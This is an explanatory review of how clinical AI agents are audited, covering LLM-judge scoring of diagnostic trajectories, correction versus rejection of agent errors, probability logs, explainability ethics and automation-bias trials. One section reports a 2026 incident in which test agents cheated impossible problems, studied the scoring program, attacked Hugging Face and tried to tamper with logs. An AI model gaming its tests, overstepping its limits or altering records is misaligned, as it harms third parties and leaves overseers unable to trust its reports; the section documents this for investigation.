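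An LLM, Qwen3.8-27B, judged every decision. It was given the patient's final diagnosis and a checklist that doctors had written for the disease, and was instructed not to penalise a system for missing a diagnosis before the evidence supported it. Three people from a pool of ten with clinical backgrounds then independently scored each decision in a sample of 300 of the 1,289 trajectories. The median was used as the final score unless the scores were far apart or someone disputed a critical action, in which case a senior physician decided.

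The sample deliberately contained a larger share of the trajectories the judge had flagged, so the researchers had to weight the results. The estimated share of correct diagnoses with an unsafe step behind them is

Σ *w*ⱼ*E*ⱼ*U*ⱼ / Σ *w*ⱼ*E*ⱼ

Here sampled trajectory *j* represents *w*ⱼ trajectories, *E*ⱼ is 1 if its final diagnosis was acceptable, and *U*ⱼ is 1 if at least one earlier decision was potentially unsafe.

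Suppose 1,000 trajectories all end in acceptable diagnoses and the judge flags 800 of them. Physicians check 80 of the flagged trajectories and 10 of the 200 unflagged ones, so each flagged trajectory they check represents 10 and each unflagged one represents 20. They find an unsafe decision in 48 of the flagged trajectories and one of the unflagged ones. The estimated share of trajectories with an unsafe decision is (48 × 10 + 1 × 20) ÷ 1,000, or 50%, instead of the judge's 80%. The method corrects for the judge's false alarms and the unsafe decisions it missed.

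### How often a correct diagnosis hid an unsafe step

The table covers only trajectories that ended in an acceptable final diagnosis.

| Source | At least one potentially unsafe decision (95% interval) | At least one unacceptable decision |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese hospital | 55.2% (43% to 67%) | 24.8% |
| MIMIC-IV | 76.2% (60% to 88%) | 51.0% |
| ASCENT | 39.6% (26% to 55%) | 24.3% |

These figures don't show that American patients would be at greater risk. The hospital figure includes GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which did not run on the other two sources, in MIMIC-IV's case because the data terms did not allow them. For the three smaller models that ran on every source, the hospital rate was 63.6%. The MIMIC-IV cases also had more chances for something to go wrong, with nearly five decisions before the final one, compared with fewer than two in the ASCENT cases. But length can't fully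 explain unsafe steps, because 40.5% of the hospital trajectories already had one within the first two checkpoints.

GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model, reached an acceptable diagnosis in an estimated 91.6% of hospital trajectories, but 35.2% of those included a potentially unsafe decision. Ranking models by final diagnosis could also mislead a buyer, because Gemma-3-27B reached an acceptable diagnosis more often than DeepSeek-V4-Pro but also took an unsafe route to it more often.

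The most common fault in the hospital cases was omitting a time-critical action (42.0%), followed by settling on a diagnosis too early (15.0%). This is a strong reason to log the options an agent considered, because a reviewer can't tell from a list of actions whether the agent rejected an omitted test or never considered it.

These figures don't measure how many patients were injured. Nobody acted on the outputs, and on a real ward a doctor might have ordered the missing drug anyway. Chen and colleagues give no comparable rate for doctors' decisions, so it is unclear whether the AI routes were less safe than human ones. A replay also can't follow an agent far from what really happened, because it has no results for tests that nobody performed.

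### The LLM judge and the clinicians

The judge rated 50.0% of all decisions potentially unsafe, while the physician-corrected figure was 23.5%. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa between the judge and the clinicians was 0.54 on whether the final diagnosis was acceptable but only 0.21 on whether a decision was potentially unsafe. These figures imply roughly the following for 1,000 decisions.

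| | Clinicians: unsafe | Clinicians: not unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: unsafe | 170 | 330 | 500 |
| Judge: not unsafe | 65 | 435 | 500 |
| Total | 235 | 765 | 1,000 |

Only about a third of the judge's alarms were correct, and it missed more than a quarter of the decisions the clinicians considered unsafe. A hospital could use a judge like this to choose what people review first, but people would also need to review a sample of the decisions it cleared.

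The result depends on the judge. Chen and colleagues rescored a subset of the hospital trajectories with GPT-6.1 Sol. Of the rescored trajectories with an acceptable diagnosis, 74.5% contained a potentially unsafe decision according to GPT-6.1 Sol, compared with 98.0% according to the original judge. A hospital that upgraded its judge between two audits might therefore think its clinical AI had become safer.

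The clinicians are a better standard, but they often disagreed with each other. Their Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure of agreement, was 0.63 on the final diagnosis and 0.23 on harm. In a separate pilot, all ten rated the same 50 suspected errors. Their kappa was 0.16 on whether the potential harm was moderate or severe and 0.04 on whether the decision was unacceptable. These scores may be low partly because the researchers chose only decisions that the judge had flagged as likely errors, and both measures tend to be low when the cases are much alike.

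Because agreement was low, the headline rate depends on how the researchers combined the scores. They used the median, so a decision did not count as unsafe if two clinicians rated its potential harm as mild and the third rated it as moderate. A hospital that counted a decision whenever any clinician considered it unsafe would get a higher rate from the same scores. The three senior physicians who settled the widest disagreements are also co-authors and helped define the criteria, although they couldn't see the judge's scores or which system had made a decision.

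The 55.2% figure is therefore much less certain than the general finding. The clinicians and all three LLM judges that Chen and colleagues tried found unsafe steps behind a large share of the correct diagnoses in the hospital cases.

### Correction and veto

Human oversight often means that a person can accept or reject what an AI system proposes. Chen and colleagues tested whether rejection is enough. They stopped trajectories at the first decision the judge had marked as an error, then let the same system continue from that point with different feedback. Clinicians rated what happened in 150 of these cases.

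| Feedback after the error | Error resolved at the next checkpoint | New potential harm within two checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | 16.0% |
| "Reject and reconsider" | 24.8% | 19.7% |
| Structured correction | 73.6% | 30.2% |

Telling the system only that its decision was wrong was hardly better than telling it nothing. The structured correction stated the problem, the right action and the clinical reason. The same content in ordinary prose worked about as well, at 72.6%, so doctors wouldn't need to fill in a special form.

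But new problems followed corrections more often than they followed bare rejections, by 10.5 percentage points. The 95% interval was 1.9 to 19.1, so the effect is probably real but could be small. The difference was in the same direction in all three sources.

Chen and colleagues suggest that corrections go out of date. A correction based on Monday's evidence may be wrong once new results arrive on Tuesday, but the system carries it forward. Claims that the current evidence didn't support made up 21% of the new problems after a correction and 13% after a rejection. If each case had one new problem, these claims would explain only about 4 of the 10.5 points. A system that changes course also takes new actions, some of which may be wrong for unrelated reasons.

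Correction still worked much better than rejection. After a correction, the error disappeared and the next decision was defensible and not potentially unsafe in 56.0% of cases, compared with 15.0% after a rejection. The figure for corrections fell to 39.6% when the researchers also required that no new unsafe problem appear within two checkpoints. A reviewer who corrects an agent should therefore check its next few decisions. The log should include the wording of the correction and the evidence behind it.

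It is less clear how well this applies to real doctors. A model drafted the corrections, and the clinicians rated only 72% of them fully valid. The clinicians also confirmed the original error in only 84 of the 150 cases. The pattern was similar in those 84, where a correction resolved the error 54 percentage points more often than a rejection did and led to new harm 11 points more often. On a ward, the doctor could also correct the agent again the next day, which the experiment didn't allow.

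### Logging a probability for every option

Bao and colleagues built Decision2Care, an agent that is easier to review because it decides without writing text. At each step, a decision model receives the patient's record so far and a question, such as which action to take next, with a fixed list of answers. It returns a probability for every answer. A separate program, the controller, then applies fixed rules. It carries out the most probable action and selects individual tests whose probability is at least 0.5. The log stores the question, the record at that point, all the probabilities and the rule.

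Decision2Care diagnosed 546 past emergency admissions covering 12 diseases and was right in 86.5% of cases. MIRA-v2, a text-writing agent, scored between 86.1% and 91.7%, depending on which of three LLMs it used. Decision2Care was significantly less accurate than the two best versions of MIRA-v2, though more than half of the gap came from gallbladder inflammation. It took a median of 2.2 seconds per case, compared with more than 90 for MIRA-v2, which makes it practical to rerun a case many times.

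For the patient with the embolism, the agent's first estimates used the history alone. It gave an inflamed gallbladder a probability of 0.89, even though the surgeon had already removed the gallbladder, and gave embolism 0.05. The probability of embolism rose to 0.45 after a CT scan of the abdomen and to 0.96 after one of the chest. A reviewer can see that the chest scan settled the diagnosis. If the agent had stopped after the abdominal scan, the log would have shown that it closed the case with the probability of embolism at only 0.45.

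The controller acted on the answers to other questions, such as which test to order next, not on these probabilities. Bao and colleagues asked for the list of possible diagnoses only after the run, using the saved record from each step. The 0.96 therefore shows how the model assessed the patient at that point, but not why the agent stopped looking.

#### Removing a result and asking again

To find out which evidence the diagnoses depended on, Bao and colleagues removed one kind of result at a time from the final record and repeated the diagnosis. Lipase and amylase are enzymes that doctors measure to diagnose pancreatitis, an inflammation of the pancreas. In the 37 pancreatitis cases with these results, removing them lowered accuracy by 54.1 percentage points, a net loss of 20 correct diagnoses. Removing any other kind of result left accuracy in pancreatitis unchanged. This is good evidence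 that the diagnosis depended on the tests a doctor would use, though a removal test can't rule out that the other results also played a part.

The same method helped explain the agent's worst mistakes. The agent was confident (at least 0.70) in 269 of the 546 diagnoses, and four of those were wrong. In each, its confidence had jumped after a single imaging report. One patient had pancreatitis, but an ultrasound report described findings "compatible with acute cholecystitis", and the agent adopted that diagnosis without ordering pancreatic enzyme tests. Removing the imaging report corrected the other three errors but not this one. When the researchers added the patient's recorded lipase result, the diagnosis stayed wrong, but the confidence fell to 0.62, low enough to send the case to a clinician.

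#### What the probabilities leave out

Auditors can inspect the controller's rules, but not the decision model that supplies the probabilities. A jump from 0.45 to 0.96 after a chest scan shows that the report changed the output, but not which words mattered or how the network combined them with the patient's history. A model that had learned a shortcut from the way radiologists phrase their reports could produce the same log. An auditor could test for this by rewording the report without changing its meaning.

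The probabilities also depend on the list of answers. In one version, the researchers used a general LLM as the decision model, labelled each answer with a letter and recorded how likely the model was to produce each letter next. They then rescaled these probabilities to total 100%. If the only two answers, A and B, had probabilities of 0.02 and 0.01, the log would show 67% and 33%, even though the model was unlikely to produce either letter. A diagnosis that isn't on the list can appear only as "other", if the list includes that option. Bao and colleagues also caution that they tested the confidence scores only for ranking cases, not for calibration.

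The study was retrospective, so the agent could obtain only results already in the records. Reports were on file for 72% of the CT scans it requested and 15% of the MRI scans. Nobody has yet tested whether clinicians who read such a log catch more errors. Bao and colleagues report no specific funding. Several hold shares in, advise or work for medical AI companies, including Synagen and StratifAI, but none declares an interest in TypeSafe AI, which makes the main decision model.

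### Inferring a motive from transcripts

A hospital can rerun Decision2Care in seconds, but after an incident involving many agents, investigators may have little more than transcripts to work from. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity problems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, tried to establish why. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a research non-profit, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices.

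Investigators concluded that the agents were trying to understand the program that scored their test, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) describes the behaviour behind that conclusion. Some test problems were impossible. The agents found ways to cheat, looked for ways to make the scoring program accept the cheats, and divided up the work of studying the program. The attack became part of that work. This explanation connects actions that would be hard to explain separately, whereas a list of the actions alone would also have fitted other motives.

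It is still an inference, drawn partly from what the agents wrote about themselves. There was also far too much material for three people to read, including more than 70,000 messages between the agents, according to noze. The investigators therefore relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident. In their report, quoted by Mother Jones, they said they noticed no specific cases of the model lying in its analysis but were "not confident we would have detected it if it occurred".

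In The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, Wijk said that the AI analysis was "very credulous" and that the agents' own reasoning often swayed it. The judge in the hospital study mostly made the opposite error, raising too many alarms. An organisation that uses an LLM as an auditor should therefore measure the LLM's errors on the task at hand rather than assume it will be too lenient or too strict.

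The records were not fully reliable either. Greenblatt (2026) writes in a summary of the report that the agents tried to tamper with logs, and noze reports that 7% of the transcripts examined were spoofed. An audit trail is better evidence if separate software writes it and the agent cannot change it.

OpenAI also set the terms of the investigation and limited it to the week of the attack, according to The Indian Express. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where their report notes it.

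A stronger test of the motive would be to rerun the agents in a secure copy of the test and give them a full description of the scoring program. The explanation would be more convincing if they then stopped looking for ways to study the program. The Decoder reports that METR has called for investigations that go further than its own, to find out whether the agents would have done something worse under other conditions and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour. METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or months.

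## Should clinicians question the basis of an AI diagnosis?

A doctor who receives an AI diagnosis may have a few minutes to decide how far to rely on it, before anyone knows whether it is right, whereas investigators can spend days reading the records after an incident. Writers on medical ethics disagree about what she should ask for. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) reviewed 34 publications on whether clinical AI must be explainable, and found no consensus and no trend towards one.

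Part of the disagreement comes from treating three different demands as one. A clinician may want to see how the model turned a scan into a probability of 87%. She may want to check the advice against independent evidence, such as an earlier scan showing that the nodule has not grown. Or she may want details of the system's validation, including which patients it covered and what errors it found.

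Based on the arguments below, clinicians have a strong claim to independent checks and validation results, and a much weaker claim to see the mechanism behind every output. A doctor can compare two scans without knowing anything about the neural network. A hospital can have excellent test results for a model that nobody can interpret, and a vendor's score can be easy to interpret but untested.

### Arguments for questioning

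A clinician is responsible for a decision even when software suggested it. Professional guidance is consistent on this, according to *Algorithmic Opacity, Clinical Justification, and the Duty of Candour in AI-Assisted Care*, a 2026 article. Because she is responsible, she should be able to give reasons for the decision. The software's output is a good reason only if she has grounds to trust the software in that case, so she has to question the output before acting on it.

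Blackman and Veerapen agree that clinicians must be critical, but deny that clinicians need an explanation from the model. A good decision can end badly, so they judge the clinician by how she reached it. They compare AI output to clinical practice guidelines. About half of guideline recommendations rest on expert opinion alone, yet doctors weigh these recommendations with everything else they know and can defend departing from them. The comparison is a little generous to AI, because a guideline usually states which patients it covers and how good the evidence is, while the radiologist's 87% comes without that information unless the hospital supplies it.

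The clinician also has information the system lacks. A patient may mention that another hospital scanned her chest five years ago, or that she would refuse surgery whatever a biopsy showed. Sometimes the relevant fact is already in the chart. *Beyond Explainability*, an essay by Hackstadt, a student intern at Santa Clara University's ethics centre, retells a case involving IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. Watson suggested a drug for a patient whose cancer had not reached the lymph nodes, although doctors use that drug only when it has. It also cited a study showing that the drug worked. A doctor could reject that advice without knowing how Watson produced it.

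A clinician needs to know which inputs an AI system uses, because its output may not be independent of her own judgment. The first Epic sepsis model took antibiotic orders as an input. If a doctor ordered antibiotics because she suspected sepsis, and then felt reassured by an alert, she would partly be treating her own suspicion as new evidence.

Patients need reasons too. Gerdes (2025) warns of "double paternalism", in which the doctor follows advice she doesn't understand and the patient then follows the doctor. Opponents reply that informed consent has never required doctors to explain mechanisms, only risks and benefits. Blackman and Veerapen add that doctors often can't explain an illness anyway. They cite estimates that up to two-thirds of patients get no biomedical explanation for at least one symptom, and some diagnoses rest only on ruling out alternatives.

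But a doctor who rules out alternatives can list them, and the patient can ask whether she missed one. The radiologist has no such list to support her 87%, but she may not need much more. Ankolekar suggests telling patients what the system recommends, what its confidence means in practice, where it is known to perform poorly and what the other options are. The radiologist could explain all of this without knowing how the model works internally, if she had its validation results. Too much technical detail can lead patients to defer to the doctor.

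The last argument is that someone who sees that a decision rests on a wrong basis can act before it leads to a wrong outcome. The pneumonia researchers did this when they read the rule about asthma and decided not to use their neural network on patients. The philosopher Alex John London, whom Blackman and Veerapen describe as a figurehead of the opposing camp, disputes the lesson drawn from this case. In a 2019 passage they quote, he points out that the model was biased only if its purpose was to estimate risk independently of current treatment. With fuller data on treatment, even a simple system would have learned that asthma patients are at high risk without intensive care.

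London is right that the prediction was accurate for patients who received the usual care. But someone had to notice that sending patients home would change that care, and the researchers noticed because they could read a rule. They had time to study a whole model and no patient waiting, so the asthma case is a better argument for showing the mechanism to auditors than to every doctor.

### The patient's right to contest

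Ploug and Holm (2020), in *The four dimensions of contestable AI diagnostics*, argue that an AI diagnosis is explainable enough when the patient can contest it effectively. A right to disagree is useless if nobody has to respond. They name four things a patient may want to contest and derive 13 pieces of information she would need to do so.

| What the patient contests | Interest at stake | What she can ask for |
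|---|---|---|
| Use of her data | Privacy, and harm from wrong or outdated records | Types of data; their sources |
| Bias | Freedom from discrimination | Training data; who labelled it; tests for bias |
| Performance | Avoiding harm from a wrong diagnosis | Accuracy; how someone measured it; key inputs behind this diagnosis; alternatives and their probabilities; what would lead to a rethink |
| Division of labour | Avoiding harm from a badly organised process | What the AI did; what the staff did; who is responsible |

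Ploug and Holm expect most patients to be satisfied with their doctor's explanation. The only duty that applies in every case is to tell the patient that AI advice played a part. Developers and hospitals must be able to provide the rest of the information on request, and hospitals must train staff to help patients understand it.

Accuracy figures alone would not be enough. A patient who knows only that a system is wrong in one case in ten can't say what her doctor should have considered instead. If she learns that the diagnosis relied on a smoking history, she can point out that she never smoked. If she has some grounds to suspect bias, she could also ask the hospital to investigate her case, for example by rerunning it with her recorded ethnicity changed.

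Ploug and Holm call contestability a weak requirement because nobody has to follow the model's calculations, and they say it does not reduce performance. This seems right for most of the 13 items, which are facts about development, testing and staffing, but the key inputs are harder to supply. For an image classifier, the hospital might have only a heat map, and if the map misrepresents what the model relied on, the patient will contest a reason that never influenced the diagnosis.

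Holm (2024) lists further rights, including a second opinion and care without AI. A second opinion partly avoids the problem with key inputs, since another doctor can assess the patient without knowing what the model relied on. Ploug and Holm also want doctors' diagnoses to be contestable, since nobody can fully reconstruct a doctor's reasoning either, but they leave the details to later work.

### Arguments against requiring explanations

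London argues that doctors already use treatments they can't fully explain. They prescribe lithium to stabilise mood, for example, although nobody is sure why it works. But surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because of a plausible theory that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer returning, until trials showed the theory was false. London concludes that careful testing deserves more trust than a good explanation, and that preferring a less accurate model puts patients at risk.

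Some writers whom Blackman and Veerapen review reply that drugs are a poor comparison. A model for detecting diabetic eye disease outperformed specialists during development, but poor lighting at a hospital in Thailand left many images ungradable. These writers argue that drug trial results usually transfer better to practice. They add that a doctor can know why she chose lithium for a patient without knowing how it works. Blackman and Veerapen answer that a failure to generalise is a problem of training data and testing, which a hospital can examine without explanations of individual outputs. They have a point, since a heat map explaining the model's output would not have made the Thai images gradable.

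They also offer a mathematical argument. Let *A* be the set of all algorithms that could do a task, *E* the explainable ones among them, and *P* their performance. Because *E* is part of *A*,

max *P* over *E* ≤ max *P* over *A*

A requirement to use explainable algorithms can therefore never raise the best achievable performance. The inequality is correct but doesn't help a hospital much in deciding what to buy, because the two sides may be equal and no hospital chooses from all possible algorithms. What *P* measures also matters, because if doctors catch more errors when they can read a model, patients could do better with a readable model that is slightly less accurate on its own.

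In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) defend reliance on opaque systems with a theory of knowledge they call computational reliabilism. On this view, good evidence that a process is reliable can justify believing its output even if a person can't follow the process, and most people trust a thermometer on the same basis.

However, a system's reliability is measured over a group, and the doctor has one patient. The fracture detector in the earlier example did much worse on the portable machine than its overall sensitivity suggested. A doctor who knew only the overall figure would trust the detector too much for a patient who couldn't leave bed. Under reliabilism, the doctor still has to ask whether the validation tests included enough patients like this one. In *Response to our reviewers*, Durán and Jongsma also discuss the worry that reliability is necessary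 but not sufficient for trust.

Other critics object to the explanations now available. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2026), in *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*, summarise these objections before answering them. Babic and colleagues (2021) called explanations generated after the fact "fool's gold", because they satisfy users' wish to engage with a system without improving their understanding of it. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) stressed that an explanation is not a justification. Even a faithful account of how a model reached a diagnosis wouldn't show that the diagnosis is correct.

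Hatherley and colleagues reply that people rely on human experts' explanations even though these often fail to match how the experts reached their judgements. A simplified explanation of an AI system can be wrong in its details and still help a doctor predict how the system's output would change with different inputs. They cite an experiment in which heat maps made radiologists more accurate, though such results vary. They would also combine these explanations with "institutional" ones, which cover who designed the system, what the designers did to avoid bias and why anyone should trust them.

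One of their own footnotes gives a reason for caution. It describes a manager who rejects a proposal, citing a real lack of money, when his actual concern is how the change would affect his role. Lack of money is a good justification, but he would still say no if the money were found. An unfaithful explanation may likewise give a medically sound reason, but a doctor can't use it to predict what the system will do for the next patient.

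Explanations could therefore help radiologists on average and still mislead one about a particular patient. Hackstadt would use them only to audit whole models, never to explain an individual prediction to a patient. That may be too strict for doctors. A heat map that highlights the metal marker in the corner of an X-ray gives the doctor a reason to look again, although a map that highlights the lung shouldn't reassure her.

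The case for explanations is stronger when a hospital is allocating scarce resources. *"Just" accuracy?*, a reply to London, argues that procedural fairness requires explainability in such cases. The care-management algorithm predicted costs accurately, but a sick patient who lost her place to someone with higher predicted costs had a legitimate complaint about the basis of the decision. Blackman and Veerapen respond that she can appeal to the person who used the output, but that helps only if this person had reasons beyond the score.

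### Responsibility without the means to exercise it

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The person who takes the blame protects the technology and the company behind it.

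If a clinician follows a wrong AI output, people can easily say she should have known better, and if she rejects a correct one, they can say she ignored the evidence. Some writers in Blackman and Veerapen's review fear that doctors will protect themselves by always following the machine. *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance*, a 2026 article, warns that clinicians may be unable to justify an override in the medical record.

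Blackman and Veerapen say that clinicians are free to disagree with an AI system and are ethically and legally obliged to be critical of it. But that freedom is of little use to a doctor who has no information about the system's errors and no time to examine the patient. An explanation attached to each output would give her neither. It might make her position worse, because a lawyer could ask why she ignored it.

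It would be fairer to hold each party responsible for the questions it can answer. *Artificial intelligence for perioperative precision in surgical oncology*, also from 2026, notes that errors can come from the model's design, its local set-up, changes in the data or the clinician, so responsibility may be spread among developers, institutions and clinicians. A doctor should answer for overlooking a fact in the chart, and a hospital that never tested the system on its own patients should answer for the errors a test would have found. This is a moral argument, and courts may divide liability differently. American regulators' treatment of some software also depends partly on whether a clinician can independently review the basis of its advice.

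### The cost in time

In the Michigan study, the first Epic sepsis model raised alerts on about 6,900 hospital stays. If a doctor spent five minutes questioning the alert on each stay, the work would take about 575 hours, or 41 minutes for each of the 843 sepsis cases the model caught. Staff would still have to look for sepsis in all the other patients, because 1,709 cases had no alert.

Many clinicians don't want to question every output. In *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications for computerised interpretation*, an interview study about heart tracings, most didn't particularly want to know how an algorithm reached its reading, as long as high accuracy was guaranteed. They also said that emergencies leave no time to reason about a computer's output. But someone has to establish that accuracy, and an emergency doctor can't do it during a shift.

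Clinicians can save time by asking for an explanation only when they disagree with the AI. A clinician quoted in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, a study of HIV care, would open the explanation only if the prediction didn't match their own impression of the patient. *Stakeholder perspectives towards diagnostic artificial intelligence*, which combines many interview studies, also found that explanations seemed to matter most when the AI and the clinician disagreed.

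Checking the basis of an AI diagnosis only when the doctor disagrees with it saves a lot of work but has two weaknesses. A doctor who sees the output first may adjust her impression to fit it, so she should record her own assessment beforehand where she can. If she and the system make the same mistake, there is no disagreement to prompt a check. The hospital can look for these shared mistakes by reviewing a sample of cases in which they agreed.

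The effort should also depend on the decision. A nurse in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* saw less need for a complex explanation when software assigns a bed than when someone is trying to tell pneumonia from chronic lung disease. Similarly, a doctor needs much more reassurance about a score before recommending lung surgery than before ordering a repeat scan.

### A sepsis alert at the bedside

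Suppose a patient triggers a sepsis alert two days after bowel surgery. The screen lists a fast heart rate, a raised white cell count and an order for antibiotics as the main reasons. The surgeon had ordered the antibiotics as a routine precaution.

| Question | Who can answer it | Why it matters here |
|---|---|---|
| Are the recorded values correct and current? | Clinician | A mistyped heart rate could have caused the alert |
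| Could something else explain them? | Clinician | Pain, bleeding and surgery can all raise the heart rate |
| What does she know that the system doesn't? | Clinician, with a list of inputs | The antibiotics don't mean that anyone suspected sepsis |
| What finding would change the plan? | Clinician | She can order a lactate test or examine the patient again in an hour |
| How often are alerts on this ward correct? | Hospital | This is her starting probability |
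| Did local testing include patients soon after surgery? | Hospital | Their normal readings differ from other patients' |
| Has the version or threshold changed since then? | Hospital, with the developer | The test results may no longer apply |
| Would the alert disappear without the antibiotic order? | Hospital if it can rerun altered cases, otherwise the developer | This tests one of the listed reasons |
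| How did the developer define sepsis in the training data? | Developer | The model may have learned to predict treatment |

If the hospital's own test found that one alert in eight on this ward is correct, the odds of sepsis are 1 to 7. The doctor examines the patient and finds new confusion, which isn't among the model's inputs. Suppose new confusion is four times as common in patients with alerts who have sepsis as in those who don't. The odds become 4 to 7, a probability of about 36%. That may well be enough to justify treatment, because delay is dangerous in sepsis.

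She can't do the same calculation with the heart rate, because the model has already used it. If every patient with an alert has a fast heart rate, noticing it again leaves the probability at one in eight. The list of inputs is therefore useful to her, even though it doesn't show how the model combined them.

Whatever the doctor decides, she should write her own findings in the record instead of copying the AI's reasons from the screen. "Newly confused since this morning, earlier antibiotics were routine, treating as possible sepsis" would be a defensible reason for treating, and another doctor could check it.

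If nobody at the hospital knows how often an AI system's alerts are correct, a clinician can't judge how much weight to give one. She can still take it as a reminder to examine the patient, but she would have to base her decision on what she finds.

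## Do clinicians catch wrong AI advice, and do explanations help them?

Researchers can test whether doctors like the one with the sepsis alert would catch a wrong alert. They give clinicians cases with known answers, plant errors in some of the AI advice, and count how often the clinicians follow the wrong advice. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice when it conflicts with one's own judgement or the evidence.

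In most of these experiments, clinicians followed much of the wrong advice, and explanations did little to stop them. The harm this advice did is harder to determine because several studies compare wrong advice with correct advice instead of with no advice. The gap they report therefore also includes the benefit of correct advice.

### The baseline from older systems

Three studies from 2021 to 2023, before chatbots were common on the wards, are still the usual starting point.

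In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) asked 265 doctors to diagnose eight chest X-rays. About half the doctors were radiologists, and the rest worked in internal or emergency medicine. Each case came with written advice, which was wrong in two of the eight. The researchers told some doctors that the advice came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist, although people had written all of it. Wrong advice lowered accuracy whether it was attributed to an AI or a radiologist. Radiologists rated the advice as poorer when they thought an AI had produced it, but wrong advice still made them less accurate. Roughly a quarter of the radiologists and four in ten of the other doctors misdiagnosed both cases that came with wrong advice.

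In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer. A supposed AI system suggested a grade for each mammogram.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

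More experienced radiologists did better, but even the best group misgraded more than half of the cases where the AI's advice was wrong. The radiologists never graded the same images without AI, so part of each gap in accuracy between correctly and wrongly advised cases may exist because correct advice helped them or because the wrongly advised images were harder.

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues gave 457 American hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute breathing failure. The clinicians' baseline accuracy without AI was 73%. Advice from a standard model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points if a heat map came with it. The researchers also tested deliberately biased models, one of which always diagnosed pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Biased advice lowered accuracy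 by 11.3 points without a heat map and by 9.1 points with one.

The heat maps should have revealed the bias, because they highlighted areas irrelevant to the diagnosis. They recovered only about 2 of the 11 points, and the 95% interval for that difference ran from −2.7 to 7.2, so they may not have helped at all. About two-thirds of the clinicians hadn't known that AI systems could be biased in this way.

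### Trials with large language models

Unlike these systems, a chatbot lets the doctor choose what to ask. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 doctors to work through written cases with either their usual references alone or those references plus GPT-4. Graders scored both the reasoning and the final diagnosis. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who worked without it.

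The researchers planted no errors in GPT-4's advice in this trial. The results suggest that doctors can also fail to use good advice, although the researchers had prepared the prompts for GPT-4 more carefully than most doctors would in clinic.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tried to fix that in *From tool to teammate*. The doctor and the AI each assessed the case, and the AI then summarized and commented on where they agreed and disagreed. The 2025 preprint of this trial of 70 clinicians reported average scores of 85% when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when the doctor did, compared with 75% for clinicians using conventional resources. The two AI workflows did not differ significantly from each other, or from the AI alone, which scored about 90%. Doctors therefore seem to benefit more from a good model through a structured comparison than through a chat window. The trial provides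 little evidence about what happens when the model is wrong, because the model was usually right.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested whether errors in AI advice worsen doctors' diagnoses in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model-Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning*. The 44 participating doctors, all in Pakistan, had completed about 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from GPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the advice on three cases. In the 2025 preprint, this group scored 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the other half. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points.

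That figure averages over all six cases. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the gap on those was about 28 points. The trial had no group without AI, so it doesn't show how many of the doctors would have missed these diagnoses anyway. Wrong advice still misled some trained doctors, but the trial had no untrained group, so it doesn't show whether training helped.

Planted errors usually appear in the AI's advice, where a reader can at least see them. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) studied consultation questions in *First, do NOHARM*, which combines a safety benchmark with a randomised study of doctors working with AI. Most of the severe harms in that work came from errors of omission, as Chen and colleagues note in their trajectory audit. A doctor can check a recommended drug against the chart, but she will notice a missing test only if she already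 has her own plan.

### Who is reading the explanation

The most detailed evidence on written explanations comes from skin images. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026) reports two experiments. In the first, 623 people without medical training each judged whether the moles in 12 pictures were melanomas. They were shown predictions from an image classifier, which was right for ten pictures and wrong for two. Some participants saw only the prediction and the model's confidence. Others also saw a heat map, similar images with the same label, or a written explanation by GPT-4V, an older LLM that can read pictures.

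AI advice raised average accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%, and written explanations produced the largest average gain. The average does not show how accuracy changed when the classifier was wrong.

| Shown with the prediction | Change when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | 63% |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | 62% |
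| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | 61% |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | 61% |

The last column doesn't appear in the paper but follows from its figures. If the AI is right in a share *p* of cases, and its advice adds *g* points when right and costs *l* points when wrong, the average change is

*pg* − (1 − *p*)*l*

This is zero when *p* = *l* / (*g* + *l*). The calculation assumes that people would react the same way to a less accurate model, which may not be true.

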